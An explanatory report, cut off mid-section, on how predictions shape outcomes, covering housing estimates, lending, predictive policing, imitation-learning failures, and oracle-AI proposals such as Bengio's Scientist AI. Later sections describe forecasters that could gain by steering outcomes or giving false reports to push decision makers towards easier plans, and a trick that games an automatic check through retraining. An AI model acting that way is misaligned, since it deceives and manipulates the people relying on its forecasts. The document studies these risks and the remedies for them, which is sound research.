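Together, these figures give a rough idea of how a valuation error affects the sale price. Suppose Zillow values a $300,000 home at $330,000, which is 10% too high. The asking price rises by 6.6%, the updated estimate remains about 7% too high, and the home sells for about 7% more than it otherwise would, or roughly $321,000. The link from the asking price to the updated estimate is a correlation, not a measured effect. Checking the original estimate against the sale price would show an error of about 3% instead of 10%, because the price has moved towards the estimate.

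Fu and colleagues saw reasons to worry that such errors would spread. Sellers and buyers paid less attention to estimates that seemed too low, so overestimates could persist longer. A home that served as a comparison for only a handful of others before it was listed could affect as many as 150 afterwards. But they found no lasting effects from the market shock of March 2020, when the US declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Zillow hides estimates that are too uncertain, and people relied less on the Zestimate where it had been far from nearby sale prices.

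In a revised version, *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (2023), Fu and colleagues used changes to Zillow's algorithm as a further test and again found that prices respond to the estimates. In simulations, however, errors soon faded. They attribute this mainly to the effects at each stage of a sale being large but below one. The petrol forecast settled down for the same reason when its influence coefficient was 0.5.

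An estimate that influences the market can still be useful. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a later study by Fu and other colleagues found that the Zestimate makes the housing market more efficient and particularly benefits poorer neighbourhoods, even though it can be less accurate there. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* puts the average gains at 5.94% in buyer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) and 4.36% in seller profits. The study attributes these gains to less uncertainty about what a home is worth, which lets sellers hold out for better offers.

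### Outcomes nobody records

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses lending to illustrate both the response loop and the recording loop. A lender's high interest rates can help cause defaults, and the lender can address this at least partly by forecasting default at a stated interest rate. That doesn't help with refused applicants, because they have no repayment record at any interest rate.

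The missing records can make a lender underestimate or overestimate risk. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants with a certain profile, 40 have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, while the other 60 have a 30% risk. Loan officers phone employers and approve only the 40, but don't record the calls. The lender then replaces the officers with a model. As before, a repaid loan earns $1,000, a default costs $5,000, and the lender approves anyone whose forecast risk is below 16.7%.

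| Who decides | Loans per 100 applicants | Default rate in the records | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who phone employers | 40 | 5% | $28,000 |
| Model trained on the officers' loans | 100 | 20% | −$20,000 |
| Model retrained on its own loans | 0 | no new records | $0 |

The first model learns from data with a 5% default rate and approves everyone. The second correctly estimates the whole group's risk at 20% and refuses everyone, including the 40 who were good customers all along. The lender then gets no new repayment data. Retraining corrects the forecast but can't recover the information the officers had gathered by phone.

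A lender can start collecting data again by approving a few applicants its model would reject. In the earlier example, the model puts the risk of default in a town at 30% when it is really 10%. If the lender approves 30 applicants there at random, it expects to lose $24,000 based on the model's forecast, but will actually make about $12,000. About three of the 30 will default. If the risk were 30%, three or fewer defaults would happen less than 1% of the time, so even this small test is strong evidence against the forecast.

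### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police departments use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and patrols then add to the records of the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

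The model assumes that each area has a fixed crime rate, that a patrol finds crime at exactly that rate, and that the department learns about crime only from patrols. If both areas have the same rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If a patrol finds crime on 11% of days in one area and 10% in the other, the first area eventually gets all the patrols, although splitting patrols in proportion to crime rates would give it 52%.

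The proposed correction is to add each crime that patrols find to the training data with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent elsewhere. Suppose two areas have equal crime rates, but one gets 80% of patrols and the other 20%. The department adds 20% of the crimes it finds in the first area and 80% of those it finds in the second. Since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, both areas add crimes to the data at the same rate, and the split of patrols moves towards 50:50. Ensign and colleagues tested the method in simulations using data from Oakland, California, and found that it prevented runaway feedback. The method needs some patrols in every area, and it can't correct for patrols finding a larger share of the offences in one area than in another.

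It is disputable how far the runaway effect applies to real departments. In the urn model it is extremely slow, because old records always count. If the two areas start with equal records, the 11% area's records must grow to about 30 billion times their initial number before it gets 90% of the patrols. If a department instead divided each year's patrols using only the previous year's records, the area would reach that share in about 23 years, because the ratio of patrols between the two areas would grow by 10% a year.

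Residents also report crimes themselves. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback without removing it, and the effect can be large.

| Where the records come from | Long-run share of patrols sent to the 11% area |
|---|---|
| Patrols only | 100% |
| Patrols, plus resident reports on 1.1% and 1.0% of days | 63% |
| Patrols, plus resident reports on 11% and 10% of days | 54% |

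Offences that residents seldom report, such as drug dealing, are therefore much more vulnerable to this problem than burglary. The model also leaves out the possibility that patrols may deter crime, which would lower the number of crimes found in heavily patrolled areas and shift the split back the other way. The most robust finding is that when areas have equal crime rates, records that begin lopsided can stay lopsided indefinitely because patrols keep confirming them.

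### What retraining comes to favour

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) disputes the broader worry that feedback loops amplify whatever a model starts with. The argument applies when part of the outcome, which Hardt calls a *stable signal*, doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, the stable signal might be a video's quality. The model's predictions also affect how long people watch, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predicted watch time.

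Suppose the average watch time is 3 minutes for a good video and 1 minute for a poor one, plus 2 minutes for every minute predicted. With an influence coefficient of 2, ordinary retraining would send both forecasts up without limit. Hardt adds a penalty to the training loss, which becomes

(forecast − outcome)² + δ × forecast².

The best forecast is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 3, retraining overcomes even a very bad start.

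| Round | Forecast for the good video | Forecast for the poor video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Long run | 1.5 | 0.5 |

By the fourth round the good video is ahead, and in the long run the forecasts have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the videos' quality. Hardt proves that this works however strong the feedback is, provided the penalty is large enough. Developers normally add such penalties to prevent overfitting, and here they keep the feedback under control.

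The forecasts themselves are far too low. People end up watching the good video for 6 minutes, four times the forecast. This error is harmless if the platform only uses the forecasts to rank videos, but not if someone needs the actual watch time. In the petrol example with an influence coefficient of 1.2, a penalty of δ = 1 makes retraining settle at a forecast of 37.5%, while shortages happen in 75% of weeks.

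The ranking is also reliable only if every video responds to promotion in the same way. Suppose the poor video gains 3.5 minutes for every minute predicted, perhaps because it plays automatically. Its forecast then settles at 2, above the good video's 1.5. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences and imply that retraining favours a mixture of quality and responsiveness to promotion. A platform that wants to rank by quality alone has to know how much of each video's watch time was caused by the platform's promotion.

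Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. A lender that refuses everyone in a town breaks that assumption. Similarly, in the urn model of policing, an area without patrols produces no records, whatever its crime rate. Residents' reports provide the stable signal that patrol records lack, which is why they limit the runaway feedback.

### When the world is moving too

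If nothing else changes, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure a model's influence. The petrol site published forecasts of 0, 0.3 and 0.45, so its forecast rose by 0.3 and then by 0.15. Hardt shows that the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.5, is the influence coefficient. The site can then calculate the fixed point as 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and publish it immediately.

The shortcut fails if something else changes in the meantime. Suppose a refinery closes after the first round and raises the base rate of shortages from 0.3 to 0.36. The third forecast is then 0.51 instead of 0.45. Because the site attributes part of the closure's effect to its own forecasts, it calculates a ratio of 0.7 and a fixed point of 1. The true fixed point is now 0.72.

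Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study such environments by treating the data in each round as a mixture:

(1 − α) × (data that respond to the model) + α × (data that change for outside reasons).

The condition for retraining to keep up becomes ε < μ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share of the data unaffected by the model in any round. If at least half the data are always unaffected, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity in the rest. But the stable model now changes between rounds, and the total loss from following it grows with the total amount it changes.

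Feedback also makes a retrained model slower to catch up. Suppose outside causes raise the chance of a shortage by one percentage point every round. Without feedback, a site that publishes the last measured rate as its forecast would be one point too low each time. With an influence coefficient of 0.5, the error settles at two points, because each forecast that is too low holds down the next measured rate.

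Another problem with a pilot study is that the people in it may not react as everyone else will. Suppose a side road takes 15 minutes, plus 0.2 minutes for every 1% of drivers who use it, and the main road always takes 25. In a trial with 2% of drivers, an app that forecasts 15 minutes for the side road is almost exactly right. If the company releases the app and 80% of drivers follow it, the side road takes 31 minutes, which is 6 minutes longer than the main road.

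*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how large such a gap can be. In its worst case, which resembles the app's, people in the sample respond in ways that make the predictions come true, while the population responds in ways that make them false. The limits depend on the sample size and on the share of people in the sample whose behaviour or outcome the predictions changed. That share is meant to estimate the response in the whole population. This would have failed for the app, because a side road can absorb a few extra drivers but not most of the city.

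An example based on German employment records from 1975 to 2017 illustrates these results. An agency tries out a model in Bavaria, uses it to assign jobseekers to training, and wants to know how well it will predict unemployment in the rest of the country. The results provide a worst-case guarantee, which limits how wrong the model could be nationwide but doesn't estimate how wrong it will be. The guarantee weakens as the agency assigns more people to training, though retraining the model on the sample altered by those assignments can strengthen it. Sending many more people to training may help them, but it makes the pilot a less reliable guide to how well the model predicts elsewhere.

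## When a model imitates an agent

The lenders, hospitals and police departments described so far used forecasts of outcomes to choose actions. Software can also choose actions by imitating a capable person, as the chess program does when it plays the moves it predicts a grandmaster would make. No optimizer searches for the highest score, so there is much less scope for exploiting the model's errors. But imitation also has failures that a larger model or more records of the same kind won't fix.

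Douglas and colleagues study two such failures. In an *auto-suggestive delusion*, the model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. In *predictor-policy incoherence*, the model chooses an action as if someone less competent will make the later moves.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Suppose a stock trader can always tell which way a price is about to move, and so buys before every rise and sells before every fall. A model learns from records that show each trade and its result, but not how the trader knew what to do. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly predicts that the trader will buy half the time and that every trade will be profitable.

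When the model does the trading, it buys or sells at random and loses money half the time. Yet after each trade it still forecasts a certain profit, because no trade in the records ever lost money. The trader's decision to buy was a sign that the price would rise, but the model's decision to buy is a sign of nothing. The trader's hidden knowledge is a confounder, like the severity of pneumonia in the hospital example, so

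P(profit | buy) = 1, but P(profit | do(buy)) = 1/2.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can avoid the delusion by treating its past actions as interventions. This means it should learn from what happened after an action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

A simulated slot machine with five arms illustrates the difference. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model then imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best. The table shows how each pull changes the odds that the chosen arm is the best one, compared with any other arm.

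| Result of the pull | Model counts its own pull as evidence | Model counts only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| Doesn't pay out | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

If the model treats its own pulls as an expert's, even a losing pull doubles the odds in favour of the arm. An expert's pull would raise the odds by a factor of 6 (0.6/0.1), and the loss lowers them by only a factor of 3. In one of three runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. It also settled on a wrong arm in another run. When the model counted only the results, it pulled the best arm in 14 of the last 15 rounds across three runs.

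This distinction is harder to build into a trained model. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, in which the model acts first and an expert who has the hidden information then reveals what they would have done. Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the expert's action, but the game continues from the model's own action. The model therefore learns to act well after a history of its own uninformed choices.

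This requires an expert to be present during training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough because they don't show what would have happened next if the model sells where the trader bought. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem. They also note that the delusion is negligible when the model can observe nearly everything the expert relied on. For example, a driving model that sees the road as well as the driver did has little hidden knowledge to make up.

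### Guesses that harden into facts

The same mechanism may contribute to hallucination, where a language model states something false as fact. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the text they continue. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the text the model learned from, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was. The guess therefore looks like it came from someone who knew, and the model builds the rest of its answer on it.

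Suppose people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time, while a model imitating them picks at random from four names. Once the model has written "Maxwell", it will continue as if the name were 95% likely to be right, though the real probability is 25%.

This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tested it on a full-scale language model. The closest controlled test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), where Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3, a Google language model, which of two numbers was a city's latitude. They then asked again, either showing or hiding the model's first answer, and in some versions added advice attributed to another model.

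Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer hidden and no advice, its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. Showing the answer gave it no new information but made it overconfident by about 21 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change their answers when the first one was visible.

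These results only partly match the theory. When the earlier answer was attributed to another model, Gemma 3 switched about a third of the time whether or not the answer was visible. If the model took any earlier answer as evidence, seeing this one should have influenced it too. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers. When they replaced its answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, the model corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying.

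*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often leave an error in their own output uncorrected but fix the same error when it comes from another source. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average "blind spot rate" of 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason before answering. A delusion could cause this, because the model would treat an error in its own text as the considered statement of a knowledgeable writer. *Self-Correction Bench* offers a simpler explanation, that some models' training data contained few examples of writers correcting themselves. Models corrected more errors when a word such as "But" or "However" was inserted after the error, so they already had at least some of the ability.

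### Planning for a weaker player

Predictor-policy incoherence can arise even when nothing about the situation is hidden. It affects *goal-conditioned* models, which predict what people did in cases that turned out well. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from sequences of situations, actions and rewards. An engineer then enters a high reward as though it were already known, and the model predicts the actions that would have gone with it. Prompting a language model to continue the work of a brilliant programmer is an informal version of the same method.

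Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One in eight of them plays three diamonds and wins. Half start with a heart, and half of those win. The overall chance of winning is therefore

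1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3. A model asked what a winner would play first therefore chooses a diamond with probability 1/3. This probability matches the records, but it is a bad guide to choosing a card because it reflects later mistakes that the model wouldn't make. Random players who start with a diamond usually lose by playing the wrong cards afterward, whereas the model would always play two more diamonds, as every winner who started with one did.

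Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe how a model that imitates recorded players chooses its first move on the wrong basis. Its probabilities reflect which first move leads to success if the players in the records make the later moves. They should reflect which first move leads to success if the model makes the later moves itself.

Conditioning on success still raises the model's chance of winning from 3/8 to 2/3. The model wins whenever it starts with a diamond and half the time when it starts with a heart, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. But it starts with a diamond, the better choice, only a third of the time, less often than if it tossed a coin. This gets worse as the plan gets longer. If winning with diamonds took ten in a row, the model would start with a diamond in only one of every 257 games. Such a model avoids any strategy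 that requires several good moves in a row, even if it would make every one of them.

Better examples in the training data reduce the problem. If one in ten of the recorded players is an expert who always plays three diamonds, the model's chance of starting with a diamond rises from 33% to 49%. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason language models need careful prompts. A prompt that identifies the writer as an expert makes the model rely less on the records of weaker writers.

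A model conditioned on a high reward can also imitate choices that succeeded only by luck. Suppose one investment always earns $20, while a gamble earns $100 one time in ten and otherwise loses $50. Everyone in the training data who earned $100 took the gamble, so a model conditioned on earning $100 will always gamble and lose $35 on average. Karwowski and Douglas cite earlier research that found systematic failures of this kind in environments that involve chance.

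### Retraining on the model's own results

Both failures shrink when developers let the model act, record the results and retrain it on them. The stock model's records would show that half its trades lost money, so the retrained model would forecast a 50% chance of profit instead of a certain one, though it still couldn't predict when to buy.

The records must include real outcomes. If the model were trained on trading histories it had made up, every trade in them would make a profit and the delusion would remain. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding large amounts of a language model's own text to its training data could reinforce its errors in the same way.

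In the card game, each round of retraining uses the winning games from the round before.

| Model | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

After the first row, starting with a diamond always leads to a win and starting with a heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to the best policy in any game with a fixed number of turns and finitely many situations and moves, provided that the original players sometimes made every possible move. If nobody in the records had ever started with a diamond, retraining would never lead the model to do so.

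Convergence can also be slow. If one move wins 50% of the time and another 49%, each round raises the odds of the better move by only 2%, so doubling them takes about 35 rounds.

Karwowski and Douglas prove that the average result never gets worse from one round of retraining to the next. They also show that when moves have predictable effects, retraining is equivalent to conditioning the original model on a stricter standard of success. For example, a model retrained three times starts with a diamond as often as a random player whose cards would have won four times in a row. The result connects retraining to two methods covered earlier, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and best-of-n. Retraining does the extra computation once, while best-of-n repeats it each time someone uses the model.

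### The padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial games.

In the padlock game, a player flips one switch at a time until 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The recorded experts know the whole code and flip only the switches that don't match it. A model can learn the first ten digits from their games but not the last five. It can also learn that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches, and this causes the delusion.

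The researchers measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. For example, a model that is certain an event will happen when its true chance is one in four scores 1.39.

| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts' games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then retrained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
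| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the false confidence but barely improved the model's ability to open the lock. The model trained only on random play did no better than someone trying 16 codes at random, even though it trained for as many steps as the other model's two stages combined. Imitating experts was therefore an efficient way to learn most of the task, and a short period of practice then largely corrected the forecasts.

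The researchers trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured incoherence by how much conditioning on a win changed the model's moves.

| Model | Score when playing first | Measured incoherence |
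|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned on winning | 0.57 | – |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 4.48 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 4.05 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 4.63 |

The model also improved when playing second, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had always played first in the games used for retraining. But the incoherence measure fell and then rose above its starting value. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts only that incoherence disappears in the limit. Still, the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that reduced incoherence explains the improvement.

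Karwowski and Douglas later revised the measure to separate coherence from skill, since a policy can be consistent with its own later choices and still be bad. The new version compares a policy with the choices that its own future results would favour. They calculated it for 140 small random decision problems, each with 4 to 122 situations. Over four rounds of retraining, better results correlated with lower incoherence, with an average correlation of 0.98. These calculations were exact and used tables of probabilities, not a trained network.

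### Signs of incoherence in language models

As of December 2026, no published test appears to directly measure predictor-policy incoherence in a full-scale language model. Karwowski and Douglas suggest starting with sequence models trained on a game such as chess, where researchers can control the training data and calculate the right answer. Existing studies of language models provide only indirect evidence.

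The theory implies that a model might infer from its own past mistakes that it is imitating a careless person, and go on to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found an effect like this. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. They edited the record of the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step.

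Making the models larger didn't help. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The models also worked out each step without seeing their earlier reasoning, and didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

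Reasoning may not be a complete solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that including failed attempts in the text lowered performance by 10–20%. The models tended to make errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. Neither outside feedback nor a model's own successful check of the earlier attempt eliminated the effect. A failed attempt at the same problem may be harder to ignore than an old running total.

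These studies concern how past errors affect the next step. Incoherence is about how a model anticipates its own later steps, which is closer to forecasting how long its work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate how long they would take to do tasks that they finished in 1 to 90 seconds. The median estimate was about six times too high for GPT-5 and nearly four times too high for GPT-4o. Their estimates were often more typical of a person doing the work, as one would expect if they were forecasting the behaviour of the people in their training data. Two small open models didn't have this bias, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

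Newer models still tend to overestimate how long their work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on much longer tasks and found that their forecasts were mostly too high. The errors may have a simpler cause than imitation, since a language model has no internal clock and no direct information about the speed of the computer it runs on. These results also don't show whether a model would avoid a good plan because it predicts that it will botch a later step, and nobody seems to have tested that.

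### Better agents, less like predictors

Douglas and colleagues argue that training AI assistants on their own outputs helps partly because it corrects delusions and incoherence. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that would otherwise only imitate experts. The agent tries alternatives to the expert's action and observes the results. The same model explains in writing why the expert's choice was better, and is then trained on a mix of these explanations and the expert's examples.

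Retraining also changes what the model predicts. After learning from its own trades, the stock model correctly predicts that it will profit half the time, but that forecast would be wrong for the trader, who always profits. After three rounds of retraining, the card model starts with a diamond 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the players it originally learned from. Developers could preserve forecasts for both the model and the people it learned from by recording who took each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action by the model and the same action by someone else as different symbols.

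A retrained model also depends on how its developers measure success, just as an optimizer depends on a reward model. Suppose good answers pass an automatic check 80% of the time, while a useless trick always passes but makes up only one answer in 1,000. Imitating all the answers would keep the trick at one in 1,000. Retraining only on the answers that pass multiplies the trick's odds by 1.25 each round, so after 31 rounds it is more common than the good answers.

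Douglas and colleagues raise the possibility of deliberately preserving these failures to limit what a powerful model can do. Developers could choose training data that leaves the model mistaken about what it controls or which long plans it could carry out. Incoherence seems better suited to this than delusion because it makes a model cautious, while delusion makes it overconfident. For example, the stock model with the delusion trades worse than the person it imitates, but it would also predict that every trade was safe.

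Neither failure would be a dependable safeguard, because the training that removes them is also the usual way to make a model more useful. A developer who wanted to keep a model a pure predictor would have to give up that training, and the model would then be unreliable when someone used it to act.

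## Predictors with no stake in the outcome

An *oracle AI* answers questions and makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals, and people decide what to do with its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed the idea in a 2012 paper as a safer way to use very capable systems. An oracle still needs training, and the natural way to train it is to reward accuracy. But a forecaster can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict, as well as by understanding it better.

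### How rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters always expect their best score from reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers use it to train language models.

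These rules are only sure to reward honesty if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. In the earlier petrol example, publishing a forecast θ makes the chance of a shortage p = 0.3 + 0.5θ. The expected squared error is

(θ − p)² + p(1 − p),

where (θ − p)² measures how inaccurate the report is and p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable shortages are. Substituting for p gives 0.30 − 0.10θ, so a higher report always scores better. This is why the performatively optimal forecast, the one with the best expected score, is 100%, which is 20 points too high, and not the accurate 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the optimal forecast is about 82%, which makes the true chance about 71%.

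In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a report as honest if it is a fixed point. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one report is a fixed point and another report scores better. If the function linking reports to outcomes is chosen at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

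Raising the petrol forecast from 60% to 61% adds only 0.000025 to the expected error through inaccuracy, because squared error hardly penalizes small misses. The change also makes shortages slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected error by 0.001025, about 40 times as much. Honest reporting is the best strategy only if this incentive to shift the forecast disappears, as it does for squared error when the fixed point is exactly 50%.

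In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Under squared error, 10% and 90% tie with an expected error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank probably survives. The lowest expected error, 0.054, comes from forecasting a 100% chance of a run, which raises the true chance to about 95%.

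The error is small when the forecaster has little influence. If there are two outcomes and each percentage point added to the report moves the true chance by at most α points, the best report under squared error is wrong by at most α/2. This limit is 25 points in the petrol example, where the actual error is 20, but only one point if α is 0.02. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. On average, the best report was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point.

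With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes must then vary enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained this way might be much worse at forecasts near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to α when α is small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that strictly proper rules still fail when experts risk an audit and a penalty for lying. A simple class of other rules works, but it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm.

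### Training that stops at honest forecasts

A better remedy is to change how training uses the score. Retraining the petrol forecast stops at 60% because each round treats the recorded outcomes as given. A training step that also counted the forecast's effect on drivers would keep raising the forecast to 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods that treat outcomes as given end at or near fixed points, which are the performatively stable forecasts. These methods include repeated retraining, gradient descent with outcomes held fixed, and prediction markets in which each trader is small.

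Such methods end up at one of the fixed points without selecting it for any purpose. In the bank example, repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 10% if it starts below 60%, and 90% if it starts above 60%.

Ordinary training on recorded data holds outcomes fixed, so it might seem that steering could arise only if someone deliberately rewarded it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other routes:

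- The model may search over possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score, because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets may keep the models with the best records and drop the rest.
- A model trained on history may generalize badly once it can tell that its forecasts affect outcomes.
- Developers may stop using gradient-based training for their most powerful models.

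Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action removes one kind of influence but creates another. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker wants a project to succeed. Plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to plan A and expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that plan A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks plan B and never tests the false claim about plan A. Plan B's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score improves to −0.56.

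Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If all are honest, each expects zero whichever plan the decision maker picks, so none gains from steering the choice towards an easier plan. Suppose one forecaster falsely claims 20% for plan A while the other honestly reports 50%, and the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. Plan A goes ahead, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.22 on average to the honest one. Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. In a toy experiment, this kind of training also removed steering that models had already learned.

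### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to train a predictor that never acquires a reason to influence outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and forecast events without acting on them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build an alternative to today's leading models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues) set out a formal safety argument in June 2026 and was revised in July. The design has four parts.

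Software rewrites each claim in the training data as a record that someone made it, so that every record is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The software records that the company made the statement on a certain date and leaves open whether the product is safe. An ordinary language model trained on a web full of flat-Earth posts learns to write that the Earth is flat. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, expect a model trained on the rewritten posts to learn more about the people who wrote them.

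The predictor learns to estimate the Bayesian probability that a statement is true, given a prior and a fixed set of records. Suppose half of all products are safe, and companies describe 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones as safe. A company's statement that its product is safe then raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 52%. The training loss is zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian probability. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

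Training must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor for what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement *consequence invariance*. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, through hypothetical questions such as "If the published forecast were 60%, how likely would a shortage be?" Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

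Ordinary code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, selects what to publish. For the petrol forecast, the scaffold looks for a number the predictor would still give after accounting for that number's publication, which is 60%. A *guardrail* then uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more. If the probability is 1% without the answer and 1.5% with it, the increase is 0.41, so a guardrail set at 0.2 would block the answer.

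The same check can apply to actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold compares these estimates with limits set by people. The whole system may then be an agent, but the predictor has no goals, and the system's goals are in code that people can inspect.

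### What the safety theorem establishes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never answering. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

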